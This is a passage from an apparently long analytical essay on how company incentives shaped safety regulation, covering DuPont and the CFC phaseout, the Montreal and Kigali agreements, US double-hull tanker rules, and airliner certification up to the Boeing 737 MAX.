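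Meanwhile, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. In 1980 the company applied to patent a way to make one of them, HFC-134a. That year the EPA proposed extending the limits on CFCs from aerosols to other uses, and DuPont helped found a trade group to fight the proposal. National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 then lowered the forecast ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes during these years. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

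### The ozone hole, the treaty and DuPont's exit

In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and it was not yet clear that CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence and found that growing CFC production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFCs. It also revived its research on substitutes that year.

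Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but still said that the science justified only a cap on production.

In early March 1988, shortly after three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its pledge from the 1970s, Heckert said the company did not intend to stop making CFCs. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific team whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over parts of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent there in winter. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phaseout. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year. That was only about 2 per cent of its revenue,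 so DuPont could afford to give them up.

The treaty's members agreed in 1990 to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. In November 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to the end of 1995. According to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*, the agency announced the same deadline for American producers in December 1993.

Substitutes arrived faster than experts had expected. A panel that the EPA convened in 1988 thought new compounds would need five to ten years to reach the market, and concluded that the biggest obstacle was the lack of global controls on CFCs. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that DuPont and its British rival ICI opened the first commercial-scale HFC-134a plants in 1990. DuPont then planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but the American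 government asked it to continue for another year because carmakers said that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that needed CFCs.

### Why did DuPont change sides?

Maxwell and Briscoe think the main reason was profit. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Producing the substitutes took hundreds of millions of dollars and advanced chemical engineering, which would keep out most small producers. Users had little reason to fight the higher price. If a refrigerator's cooling circuit holds a quarter of a kilogram, a tenfold rise from $1.50 a kilogram adds about $3.40 to the cost of the appliance. Redesigning the compressor could cost manufacturers more, but they could spread that cost over several years. No customer would pay even $3.40 more while CFCs were on sale, so the new market depended on a ban.

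Falkner focuses more on corporate power and the divisions between companies. Governments never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was feasible. When DuPont endorsed a phaseout, other producers and users found it harder to argue that one was impossible. The German firm Hoechst, which got only 0.5 per cent of its turnover from CFCs, later set a phaseout target of 1995, and the German government pressed the rest of the European Community to adopt the same date. This account explains well how the treaty became stricter, but it leaves open why DuPont moved first.

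Heckert attributed DuPont's decision to the science, saying the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Fear of domestic law probably mattered too. By 1986, Steed and the head of the industry's trade group believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted, and EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. A strict American law could have caused losses like those from the aerosol ban. DuPont therefore had a reason to prefer a milder treaty that also bound the Europeans, even if it expected no extra profit from the substitutes.

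The timing suggests that profit was not the whole explanation. DuPont had promising chemicals by the late 1970s and a patent application in 1980, yet it fought regulation and shelved the research. If having a substitute had been reason enough to support a worldwide ban, DuPont could have campaigned for one then. Between 1980 and 1986, the ozone hole was discovered and new regulation became more likely, and both made a market for substitutes more plausible.

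The basic patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s, decades before DuPont turned against the chemicals, which undercuts the popular theory that it did so because its patents were expiring. GM had patented the family within about a year of the 1928 discovery, and American patents then lasted 17 years. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials denied that expiring patents influenced the company. The patent on HFC-134a was new enough to be useful in 1986, but it did not give DuPont a monopoly because other large companies soon developed their own ways to make the chemical.

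Two European producers, ICI and the French firm Atochem, also had the skill to make substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the two firms had the same long-term interest as DuPont. But they resisted strict limits in 1987 and suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough. They still sold CFCs for aerosols and faced much less pressure from their governments. If profit from substitutes had been decisive, they should have moved at about the same time as DuPont.

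The March 1988 decision fits the scientific explanation best, because no new product or law appeared in the three weeks between Heckert's refusal and the company's reversal. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company made the important choice in 1986, and that the findings only sped up a transition already under way. The senators' letter and the prospect of a stricter treaty must also have made delay look less attractive.

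DuPont's conduct after 1988 is the best evidence that commercial interest shaped producers' positions on substitutes. Many of its early substitutes were HCFCs, which contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone than CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs and lobbied against early limits on them. It argued that such limits would lead users to hold on to CFCs, which would put more chlorine into the air. This was a reasonable argument, but it also suited the company. Governments tended to support the substitutes their own companies sold. ICI had invested more heavily in HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and encouraged the British government to favor an early move to them. In 1992 the American delegation won permission to use HCFCs in large buildings' air conditioners until 2030, with support from France, where Atochem also made HCFCs.

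On balance, DuPont seems to have acted when it did because of the science and the threat of American law, and the substitutes made it much easier for the company to support a worldwide ban instead of fighting it.

The market for substitutes was smaller than producers had expected. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, and world use of the CFC they had relied on fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons over the HCFC that chemical companies offered. Seidel and colleagues cite an estimate that by 1997 HCFCs and HFCs together had replaced only about 20 per cent of the CFCs that users would otherwise have bought. At that volume, the substitutes would have had to sell for five times the old CFC price to bring in the same revenue.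 HFC-134a eventually sold for only a little over twice the CFC price, after inflation, which implies less than half the revenue. Congress also taxed the extra profits from the remaining CFCs.

### Why countries could not gain by staying out

A country that kept making cheap CFCs might have taken over the refrigerator industry from the countries that gave them up. The Protocol prevented this by restricting trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. A factory outside the treaty could sell CFC refrigerators only to other non-members, a market that shrank as more countries joined. It also could no longer buy CFCs from members, which made nearly all the world's supply. Andersen and colleagues add that many factories in developing countries belonged to multinationals based in member states, or exported to those states, and so had to switch away from CFCs anyway.

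Trade limits threatened poorer countries with losses but did not pay for new equipment. Industrial countries used over 80 per cent of CFCs, and poorer countries objected to paying for damage they had not caused. The Protocol gave countries with low use per person a grace period, and in 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of compliance. The fund paid $150 million to end CFC production in China and $82 million to end it in India, with the amounts based on lost profits and the early closure of plants. China put $17 million of its payment into an HFC-134a plant that used a Chinese company's own patents. Indian producers tried to license a foreign process, but every offer required a very high fee, a minority stake in a joint venture or limits on their exports.

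China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created and just as the trade limits were beginning to take effect, so the timing can't show which mattered more. The fund and the trade limits each made up for a weakness in the other. With only the fund, it would still have been profitable to undermine the treaty from outside, and trade limits alone might have driven poor countries to trade among themselves. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

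### HCFCs, HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Each replacement removed or reduced one harm and left another.

| Chemical | What it improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | did not poison people or burn, unlike earlier refrigerants | destroy ozone and trap heat |
| HCFCs | do much less damage to ozone | still destroy some ozone and trap heat |
| HFCs | contain no chlorine | trap heat, often over a thousand times as much as carbon dioxide |
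| HFOs | trap very little heat | can burn, and cost more at first |
| Hydrocarbons | spare the ozone layer and trap very little heat | burn easily |

A gas's *global warming potential* is the warming from a kilogram of it over a century compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and HFC-134a has about an eighth of the potential of the CFC it replaced. In home air conditioners, however, the potential rose from about 1,750 for R-22, an HCFC, to 2,088 for R-410A, the mixture of HFCs that replaced it, according to SlashGear's *R-410A Refrigerant Isn't Banned* (2026).

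Producers' interests also affected which substitute won. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. Germany's larger manufacturers at first campaigned against the design, but by 1996 about 90 per cent of new household refrigerators there used it. Falkner notes that the technology already existed and that manufacturers had rejected it. Hydrocarbons are cheap and anyone can sell them, so chemical companies had little reason to promote them. American fire-safety rules kept the refrigerators out of the United States.

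In 2007, treaty members agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner, mainly to protect the climate. In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, they agreed to reduce HFCs too, although HFCs do almost nothing to ozone. The Kigali Amendment requires most industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and gives poorer countries until the 2040s to make similar cuts. Chemical companies again had a substitute ready. Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, were already making HFOs or planning plants to make them.

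### The American HFC rules in 2026

The United States carries out the phase-down through the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which limits the total supply of HFCs to 60 per cent of the baseline until the end of 2028, 30 per cent from 2029 and 15 per cent from 2036. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how the EPA runs the program (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

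The EPA also restricts which HFCs manufacturers may put in new equipment, and on 26 May 2026 it relaxed some of those restrictions. New supermarket refrigeration systems would have had to use refrigerants with a warming potential below 150 or 300, depending on the system. National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) reports that the limit will instead be 1,400 until 2032. Cold-storage warehouses and semiconductor makers also got more time. The EPA estimated the savings at $976 million, mostly for supermarkets, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026).

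Many of the companies the rule regulates opposed the relief. The head of the equipment makers' trade association called the policy "reckless" and warned that refrigerant prices could rise, according to *They're Called 'Super Pollutants'* from Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet. The law is still shrinking the supply of HFCs, while the new rule lets supermarkets install more equipment that needs them. HARDI, which represents equipment distributors, sued in June with two contractors' associations. They say the original timetable followed dates that industry had proposed in 2021, and that the EPA itself predicts refrigerant prices will be 12 to 24 per cent higher by 2029 (HARDI, 2026).

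The same groups support another part of the rule, which lets them install home air conditioners that use R-410A and are already in stock. Both positions fit their financial interests, since the first change makes their refrigerant scarcer and the second keeps their inventory from becoming worthless. In August, industry groups asked the court to speed up the case, arguing that the delay harms manufacturers that have already invested in compliance (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). These manufacturers now face the problem of adopting alone, because a competitor that never invested can keep selling the older equipment.

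Eighteen states, Washington, D.C., and New York City sued the EPA in July to restore the stricter limits (SEJ, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026). Alta Refrigeration, a manufacturer in Georgia, is also suing, but because it says the EPA did not loosen the rules enough (McKenna, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026).

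## One large market sets the design for the world: double-hull oil tankers

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked because many governments applied them together. One government can get a similar result alone if enough of the world's business passes through its territory. A *market-access rule* is a requirement that a state imposes on everyone who wants to trade there, foreign or domestic. If a town lets only taxis with meters pick up passengers at its railway station, taxis from neighboring towns will fit meters too if the station brings them enough fares.

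A ship's *flag* is the country where its owner has registered it, and that country's law normally governs the ship's design. Owners can register almost anywhere, so a country that tightened the rules for its own ships would mostly lose them to other flags. According to the National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991), a study for the US Coast Guard, more than 80 per cent of the tankers calling at American ports flew foreign flags, so a rule for American ships would have missed most of the traffic. Nearly half the world's tankers called at American ports in any given year, and a rule for those ports would reach them whatever their flag.

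### Why shipowners would not act alone

In the mid-1990s no owner controlled as much as 5 per cent of the world's tankers. One tanker delivers oil as well as another, and newcomers can enter the business easily, so owners have to take whatever rate the market offers. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports that modern tankers earned less than their full cost in 16 of the previous 20 years. An owner who spent more on a safer ship usually had no profit to cover the extra cost. The harm from a spill fell mostly on fishermen, coastal towns and wildlife. Shipyards already knew how to build tankers with two hulls, but in 1990 only 4 per cent of the world fleet had them.

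### How a double hull limits a spill

A double-hull tanker has a second layer of steel around its cargo tanks, about two meters inside the outer hull on a large ship. The space between the hulls carries sea water as ballast when the ship has no cargo and stays empty when the ship is loaded. If a rock tears only the outer hull, the sea floods the gap and the oil stays in its tanks. If the rock reaches the inner hull, oil escapes, though usually less of it. The second hull doesn't prevent accidents and does little to help a ship that explodes or breaks in two. It also creates a hazard, because oil vapor can leak into the gap and ignite.

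The pressure of the sea can also limit a spill. Suppose a single-hulled tanker floats with its bottom 20 meters below the surface and its tanks filled to 26 meters. Oil is lighter than water, so it presses down on the bottom as hard as 22.4 meters of fresh water would, while the sea presses up as hard as 20.5 meters would. If the bottom tears, oil runs out until its level falls to 23.8 meters, a loss of about 8 per cent. If the crew had filled the tanks only to that level, almost no oil would have run out at first, although waves and currents could still wash some away later.

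A *mid-deck tanker* gets the same effect with a full cargo. A horizontal deck halfway up divides each tank, so only 13 meters of oil rests on the bottom, and seawater flows in if the bottom tears. The ship has double sides to protect it in collisions but only a single bottom.

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez*, a single-hulled tanker, struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Henry Marcus, the engineer who chaired the 1991 study, said the impact was so great that "both hulls would have been punctured" on a double-hulled ship, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991). The Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have cut the spill by up to 60 per cent (Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*). Both may be right, since a smaller hole in the inner hull would let out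 less oil.

The Senate's bill on oil spills did not at first require double hulls. Oil lobbyists thought slow negotiations in Congress were helping them, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* reports that the delay only allowed time for more tanker accidents. Senators then proposed a double-hull requirement, and the administration of President George H. W. Bush endorsed it. An opponent writing in Oil & Gas Journal's *Double Hulls, Double Bottoms* asked Congress to wait a few months for the evidence. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without waiting, and Bush signed it on 18 August 1990, months before the National Research Council finished its study.

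The Act required a double hull on any new tanker ordered after 30 June 1990 that would trade to the United States. Congress also set an age limit for existing ships. For large single-hulled tankers, the limit fell from 28 years in 1995 to 23 in 2000 and stayed there, so a ship built in 1973 had to leave American trade in 1998 and one built in 1985 had to leave in 2008. No single-hulled tanker could enter after 2010. Ships with only a double bottom or double sides could keep trading there until January 2015.

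This schedule had little effect on most owners, because few tankers older than 25 had been calling at American ports. Congress also let single-hulled ships unload until 2015 at offshore ports or into smaller tankers at sea. The National Research Council concluded in 1998 that this exemption, combined with lighter loading, had virtually nullified the age limit for the largest ships.

The Act also raised the limit on a tanker owner's liability for a spill. Under the old federal law, liability for clean-up usually stopped at $150 per gross ton, a measure of the ship's size. The new limit for large tankers was $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship as big as the *Exxon Valdez*, that raised the limit from about $14 million to about $114 million. The new limit did not apply if the owner had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and states could demand more under their own laws.

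### From American ports to the whole fleet

Under the American rule, owners could send excluded tankers to Europe or Asia instead of scrapping them, so other countries had reason to fear receiving these old ships. According to Spyrou (1991), in *Designing the Environment-Friendly Oil Tanker*, owners and shipyards did not know whether a ship built to the American rule would satisfy whatever international rule came later.

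In November 1990 the United States proposed a worldwide requirement to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The IMO's members agreed to a similar rule, which took effect in July 1993. It required new tankers above 5,000 tons' capacity to have a double hull, a mid-deck with double sides, or another design that the IMO accepted as equivalent. Owners had to retire or convert existing single-hulled tankers at 30 years old, so the last would be gone by 2023.

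Two spills led regulators to shorten that timetable. The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in November 2002, both single-hulled and loaded with heavy fuel oil. In 2003 the European Union adopted another market-access rule, barring single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports. The IMO brought forward the end date for most single hulls, first to 2015 and then to 2010, though governments could let some ships continue until 2015.

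### What the double hull cost

The National Research Council's 1991 committee considered several dozen proposals and kept 17 for comparison, including a concrete hull and a bow designed to grind down rocks. The committee used a study by Det norske Veritas, a Norwegian society that inspects and certifies ships, to estimate how much oil the more practical designs would spill in a standard mix of groundings and collisions. It supplied the remaining figures from its own judgment, including those for the mid-deck design. The table shows some of the results from the committee's economic chapter, *Benefits and Costs of Design Changes*, with each spill given as a percentage of the spill from a tanker that met the international standard of the time.

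| Design | Spill, small tanker (%) | Spill, very large tanker (%) | Extra cost of US oil shipping ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double sides | 133 | 109 | 339 |
| Smaller tanks | 72 | 64 | 430 |
| Double bottom | 66 | 40 | 462 |
| Double hull | 56 | 29 | 712 |
| Mid-deck with double sides | 47 | 28 | 872 |
| Double hull, loaded to balance the sea | 50 | 26 | 2,047 |

Hopkins (1992), in *Oil Spill Reduction And Costs Of Ship Design Regulation*, gives costs for five designs that range from $462 million to about $2 billion a year, with the ordinary double hull near the lower end. Hopkins, an economist who sat on the committee, thought the costs were substantial relative to the benefits and argued that Congress's focus on design distracted it from maintenance and operation.

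In a typical year, groundings and collisions spilled about 7,500 tons of oil in American waters. Double hulls would have prevented 3,300 to 5,300 tons of that, at a cost of $134,000 to $216,000 for each ton prevented. Studies of earlier spills had estimated the clean-up and environmental damage at $12,000 to $68,000 a ton. In a year as bad as the worst of the 1980s, when 40,000 tons spilled, double hulls would have cost $25,000 to $40,000 for each ton prevented. Whether they were worth the cost therefore depended heavily on how often disasters happened and how much one valued the wildlife they killed.

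Brown and Savage (1996), in *The Economics Of Double-Hulled Tankers*, estimated that the benefits were only 20 per cent of the costs. They found that the benefits would still be less than half of the costs even if double hulls prevented every spill from a collision or grounding and every gallon did as much damage as in Alaska. They put the cost at 14 cents a barrel, and using the 1998 committee's figure of 10 cents would raise their estimate only from 20 to 28 per cent. In the first section's symbols, *c* was probably larger than *H*, so the double hull is a safer design that won although it may not have been worth its price.

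Few people had a strong reason to resist the requirement. Ten cents a barrel is about a quarter of a cent a gallon, and owners can pass the cost on if they all have to pay it. The extra cost of double hulls also fell after the law passed. Maritime Reporter (1992) put the price gap between single- and double-hulled tankers at 20 to 25 per cent in 1990–91 and forecast a fall to perhaps 10 per cent by 1996. The 1998 committee found a gap of 9 to 17 per cent, although double-hulled tankers cost 5 to 13 per cent more to run.

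### Did anyone pay more for a double hull?

After 1990 many people expected a *two-tier market*, in which charterers, the companies that hire tankers, would pay more for a double-hulled ship than for a single-hulled one. With such a premium, buyers could have brought in the safer design on their own. Shipbrokers told the National Research Council that they could not confirm that the premium existed. They thought charterers would prefer a better ship only if the rate was the same.

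Michael Tamvakis tested the brokers' impression on about 14,000 hirings of crude oil tankers between 1989 and mid-1993. After the Act passed, ships bound for the United States earned more than ships bound elsewhere. But single-hulled ships in the smallest group, of 60,000 to 80,000 tons, also earned 16 to 20 per cent more on the American route, so the premium can't have been for double hulls. The 1998 committee thought owners were mainly charging for the risk of a lawsuit and for more expensive insurance. Outside American trade, only the very largest double-hulled ships seemed to earn a premium, which was about 16 per cent but based on few observations. The committee judged that the premiums were too small for owners to recover the cost of a new ship.

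Bulk carriers, which haul cargoes such as grain and ore, show a similar pattern. *Does quality pay?* (Tamvakis and Thanopoulou, 2000) found that charterers rarely paid more for younger ships, and the premium never exceeded 10 per cent.

Simulations in *Is there potential for a two-tier tanker market?* (Strandenes, 1999) suggest why the American rule alone was not enough. High-quality tankers earned a premium only after demand for them rose by 30 per cent, which happened only if Western Europe also closed its ports to substandard ships. Even then the premium lasted three to five years, because higher rates led owners to build more high-quality tankers.

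A clear price difference appeared later, on the route from the Persian Gulf to Asia. According to Seatrade Maritime's *Poten* (2008), very large single-hulled tankers earned about $5,000 a day less than others in 2007. In December of that year a crane barge holed the single-hulled *Hebei Spirit* off South Korea, and the gap widened to $21,000 a day in early 2008. At 1996 prices, a second hull on such a ship cost roughly $4,200 a day, including higher running costs and assuming a 10 per cent return over 20 years. Ships had become more expensive by 2007, so a $5,000 gap may not have covered the cost of the second hull, but a $21,000 gap very probably did. By then, however, single hulls had only a few years left under the international rules. Some large charterers responded to the discount by hiring more single-hulled ships, even though several had promised to use fewer.

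The evidence suggests that buyers would not have adopted the double hull on their own. They started to favor it once a law had set an end date for single-hull tankers and a spill had embarrassed the companies that hired them.

### Would spills have fallen anyway?

Tanker spills had been declining for years before the law. *Conflicts*, an article on oil and water, gives a peak of 640,000 tons worldwide in 1979 and a total of 1.14 million tons for the 1990s. Ten accidents caused 73 per cent of that total, so a single accident can reverse a trend.

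American waters had 18 spills of more than a million gallons between 1973 and 1990, about one a year, and none from 1991 to 1995. If these spills had continued at random at the old rate, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1 in 100. Double hulls can't explain the improvement, because the Act did not retire its first single-hulled ship until 1995. The National Research Council credits owners' greater fear of the cost of a spill, the Act's higher liability, and stricter inspections by ports and customers. So liability probably caused much of the early improvement by preventing accidents. It also gave some oil companies a reason to leave the tanker business and hire other owners' ships, which could weaken its effect if the new owners had less to lose.

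The effect of the hull itself is easier to see in the size of spills after an accident. In *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, Yip, Talley and Jin analysed Coast Guard investigations of accidents from 2001 to 2008, using a regression suited to data in which many accidents spill nothing. On average, a double hull reduced the size of the spill by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for barges. The 1998 committee had predicted from engineering calculations that replacing all single-hulled vessels with double-hulled ones would cut the oil lost in collisions and groundings by two-thirds. The tanker result is close to that, but double-hulled ships in those years were also generally newer, which may explain some of the reduction.

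### The cost of naming one design

The Oil Pollution Act required a specific design, the double hull, whereas the Clean Air Act set emissions limits and let carmakers choose how to meet them. The Oil Pollution Act also directed the Transportation Secretary to study whether other designs would protect the sea equally well, but the United States approved none for large tankers. The IMO accepted the mid-deck tanker, but owners could not take one to American ports and bought double hulls instead, a kind of lock-in produced by the law.

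Based on the 1991 figures, the loss from not building mid-deck tankers was probably small. The mid-deck design spilled slightly less than the double hull in small tankers and about the same in very large ones, but it cost more and was unproven. It could leak in slow-speed groundings where a double hull would not, and a crack in the middle deck would defeat the design's purpose. However, shipyards improved the double hull through use, and nobody could do the same for the mid-deck design, so its eventual cost and performance are unknown.

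A more serious problem was that the rules allowed poorly designed double hulls. More than half the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 tons had cargo tanks that ran the full width of the ship, with no lengthwise wall to divide them. The 1998 committee calculated that double-hulled ships with undivided tanks would spill about twice as much oil on average as those with divided tanks. Of the 19 double-hull designs it analysed, four could become unstable while loading or unloading, and several ships had already become unstable at terminals. The committee asked the Coast Guard to judge new ships by how much oil they would probably lose in an accident, as the IMO already did when it compared other designs with the double hull.

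## Approval before sale: airliner certification

Before a new airliner carries paying passengers, aviation regulators judge it by the failures it is likely to suffer. This is an example of *approval before sale*, a rule that a maker must show a regulator that its product is safe before selling it. Many safety rules are enforced later. American carmakers, for example, declare themselves that a new model meets the safety standards, and the government can order a recall or impose a fine if they were wrong.

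When a product must be approved before sale, doubt about its safety no longer favors the seller. Ethyl sold its lead additive for decades while doctors looked for proof of harm, but an aircraft maker cannot deliver an airliner until it has satisfied the regulator. The maker therefore has a strong reason to produce evidence, but also a reason to steer the regulator away from questions that would take a long time to answer. Slow approval can also keep out a design that is safer than the aircraft already flying.

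### How an airliner gets its certificate

In the United States, the maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a *type certificate*, which covers the design. The maker and the FAA agree on the *certification basis*, the list of regulations that the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force when the maker applies, plus special conditions for new features that those rules do not cover. They also agree on how the maker will prove compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The maker does most of the work, the FAA reviews the parts it considers most important, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues the certificate. Each aircraft then needs its own *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

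Engineers sort possible failures by their worst effect and show that the serious ones will be rare enough.

| Class of failure | Worst effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper that proposes numerical limits for AI systems, cites the one-in-a-billion figure as evidence that regulators can set such limits for very complex machines. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once every 67 years. Flight tests can't confirm a rate that low, because a 2,000-hour program would have to run 500,000 times to produce one such failure on average.

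Engineers instead calculate the failure rate of a system from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. Two independent sensors would both go wrong in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. A system that acts on one sensor can meet only the limit for major failures, while a system that acts only when both agree can meet the limit for catastrophic ones. The class that engineers assign to a failure therefore determines how much backup the design needs.

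A maker that changes an old design can apply for an amended type certificate. Unchanged parts can stay under older rules, and the FAA can waive a newer rule that would be impractical to meet. Like the exemption of old power plants from the scrubber rule, these allowances make it cheaper to keep an old design going.

The FAA has long relied on *delegation*, in which a maker's employees check compliance on the agency's behalf. It does this because it has too few engineers to check everything and the maker's engineers know the aircraft best. In 2005 it gave large makers more control over this work through a program called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, the employees who act for the FAA are called authorized representatives, and Boeing pays their salaries.

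### Why safety and competition often agree in aviation

American aviation firms lobbied for federal regulation in the 1920s, when frequent crashes were scaring away passengers and investors. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. By the test in the first section, firms lobby this way when they would gain from a common rule. Careful airlines would gain because careless ones were giving all flying a bad name.

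Crashes are hard to hide, and government investigators publish their causes. An airline whose plane crashes loses the aircraft, its crew and some of its customers, so it bears far more of the harm than a shipowner whose oil reaches someone else's beach. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and a dangerous model can damage either company for years. Passengers can do little to punish an unsafe model, though, because they choose flights mainly by price and schedule and may not notice which model they are flying on until they board.

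Higgins estimates in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation since the first powered flight, and that the recent risk of dying on an American airline is almost zero. But in January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

In a 2020 study, Will Hunt asked whether competition was pushing aviation firms to adopt AI before it was safe. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt drew on interviews with people in the industry and found little evidence that it was. Firms used AI to plan routes and predict repairs but kept it away from flight controls. Hunt described a gentle "race to the top" in safety standards. Airlines discouraged manufacturers from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected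 because any suggestion that some airliners are unsafe worries all passengers, and Airbus withdrew the advertisement.

Hunt's finding is weaker evidence about competition than it looks. Firms were waiting for regulators to decide how to certify AI, and nobody can sell an airliner with uncertified flight controls. Their caution might therefore come from the approval rule and disappear without it. Gupta also reports that a long certification process postpones returns and strains firms short of cash, which gives those firms a reason to want less certification.

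### Ground-proximity warning

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft had no *ground-proximity warning system*, a device that sounds an alarm when a plane gets too close to the ground. AOPA, an American pilots' association, calls the crash the latest in a long string of similar ones.

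Airlines could already buy the device. A crash of this kind cost an airline a great deal, but each airline had so few that it saw little reason in its own record to spend money on preventing them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA ordered all airlines to fit the device before investigators had reported on Flight 514. The FAA had to make this a rule for operating aircraft because the planes at risk had received their type certificates years earlier.

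The device was an add-on, and the FAA extended it to smaller aircraft in steps. In 1992 the agency required warning systems on turbine aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. According to the FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations*, it had compared the device with a simpler advisory system and found that the device gave fewer unwanted alarms. In June 1994 a Learjet with fewer than ten passenger seats crashed near Dulles, killing 12 people, and investigators asked for a lower threshold. The final rule of March 2000 lowered it to six seats (FAA (2000)).

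The first version of the device measured the distance to the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. An improved version that appeared in 1996 compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, according to NBAA, a business aviation association. The 2000 rule required a system of this type.

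By 2006, at least 95 per cent of people flying on American airlines had this protection, and no American aircraft fitted with it had flown into terrain (SKYbrary's *TAWS* (2006)). Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* reports that almost 99 per cent of flights worldwide now have some form of the device and that the rate of crashes into terrain has fallen sevenfold since 1998. Satellite navigation and better radar warnings for air traffic controllers came into wider use during the same years, so the device probably does not account for the whole decline.

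### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that Airbus said would burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small airplane instead of putting new engines on its 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing changed its plan and put new engines on the 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an analyst's estimate that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion.

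Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could learn to fly the MAX from a short computer course, without time in a simulator. It agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest ordered 150 planes in 2011, so $150 million was at stake. Managers treated the short course as a design objective, and they rejected an extra airspeed indicator partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

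The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and in some conditions its nose could rise too far. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The MAX had two *angle-of-attack sensors*, which measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, but MCAS used only one at a time.

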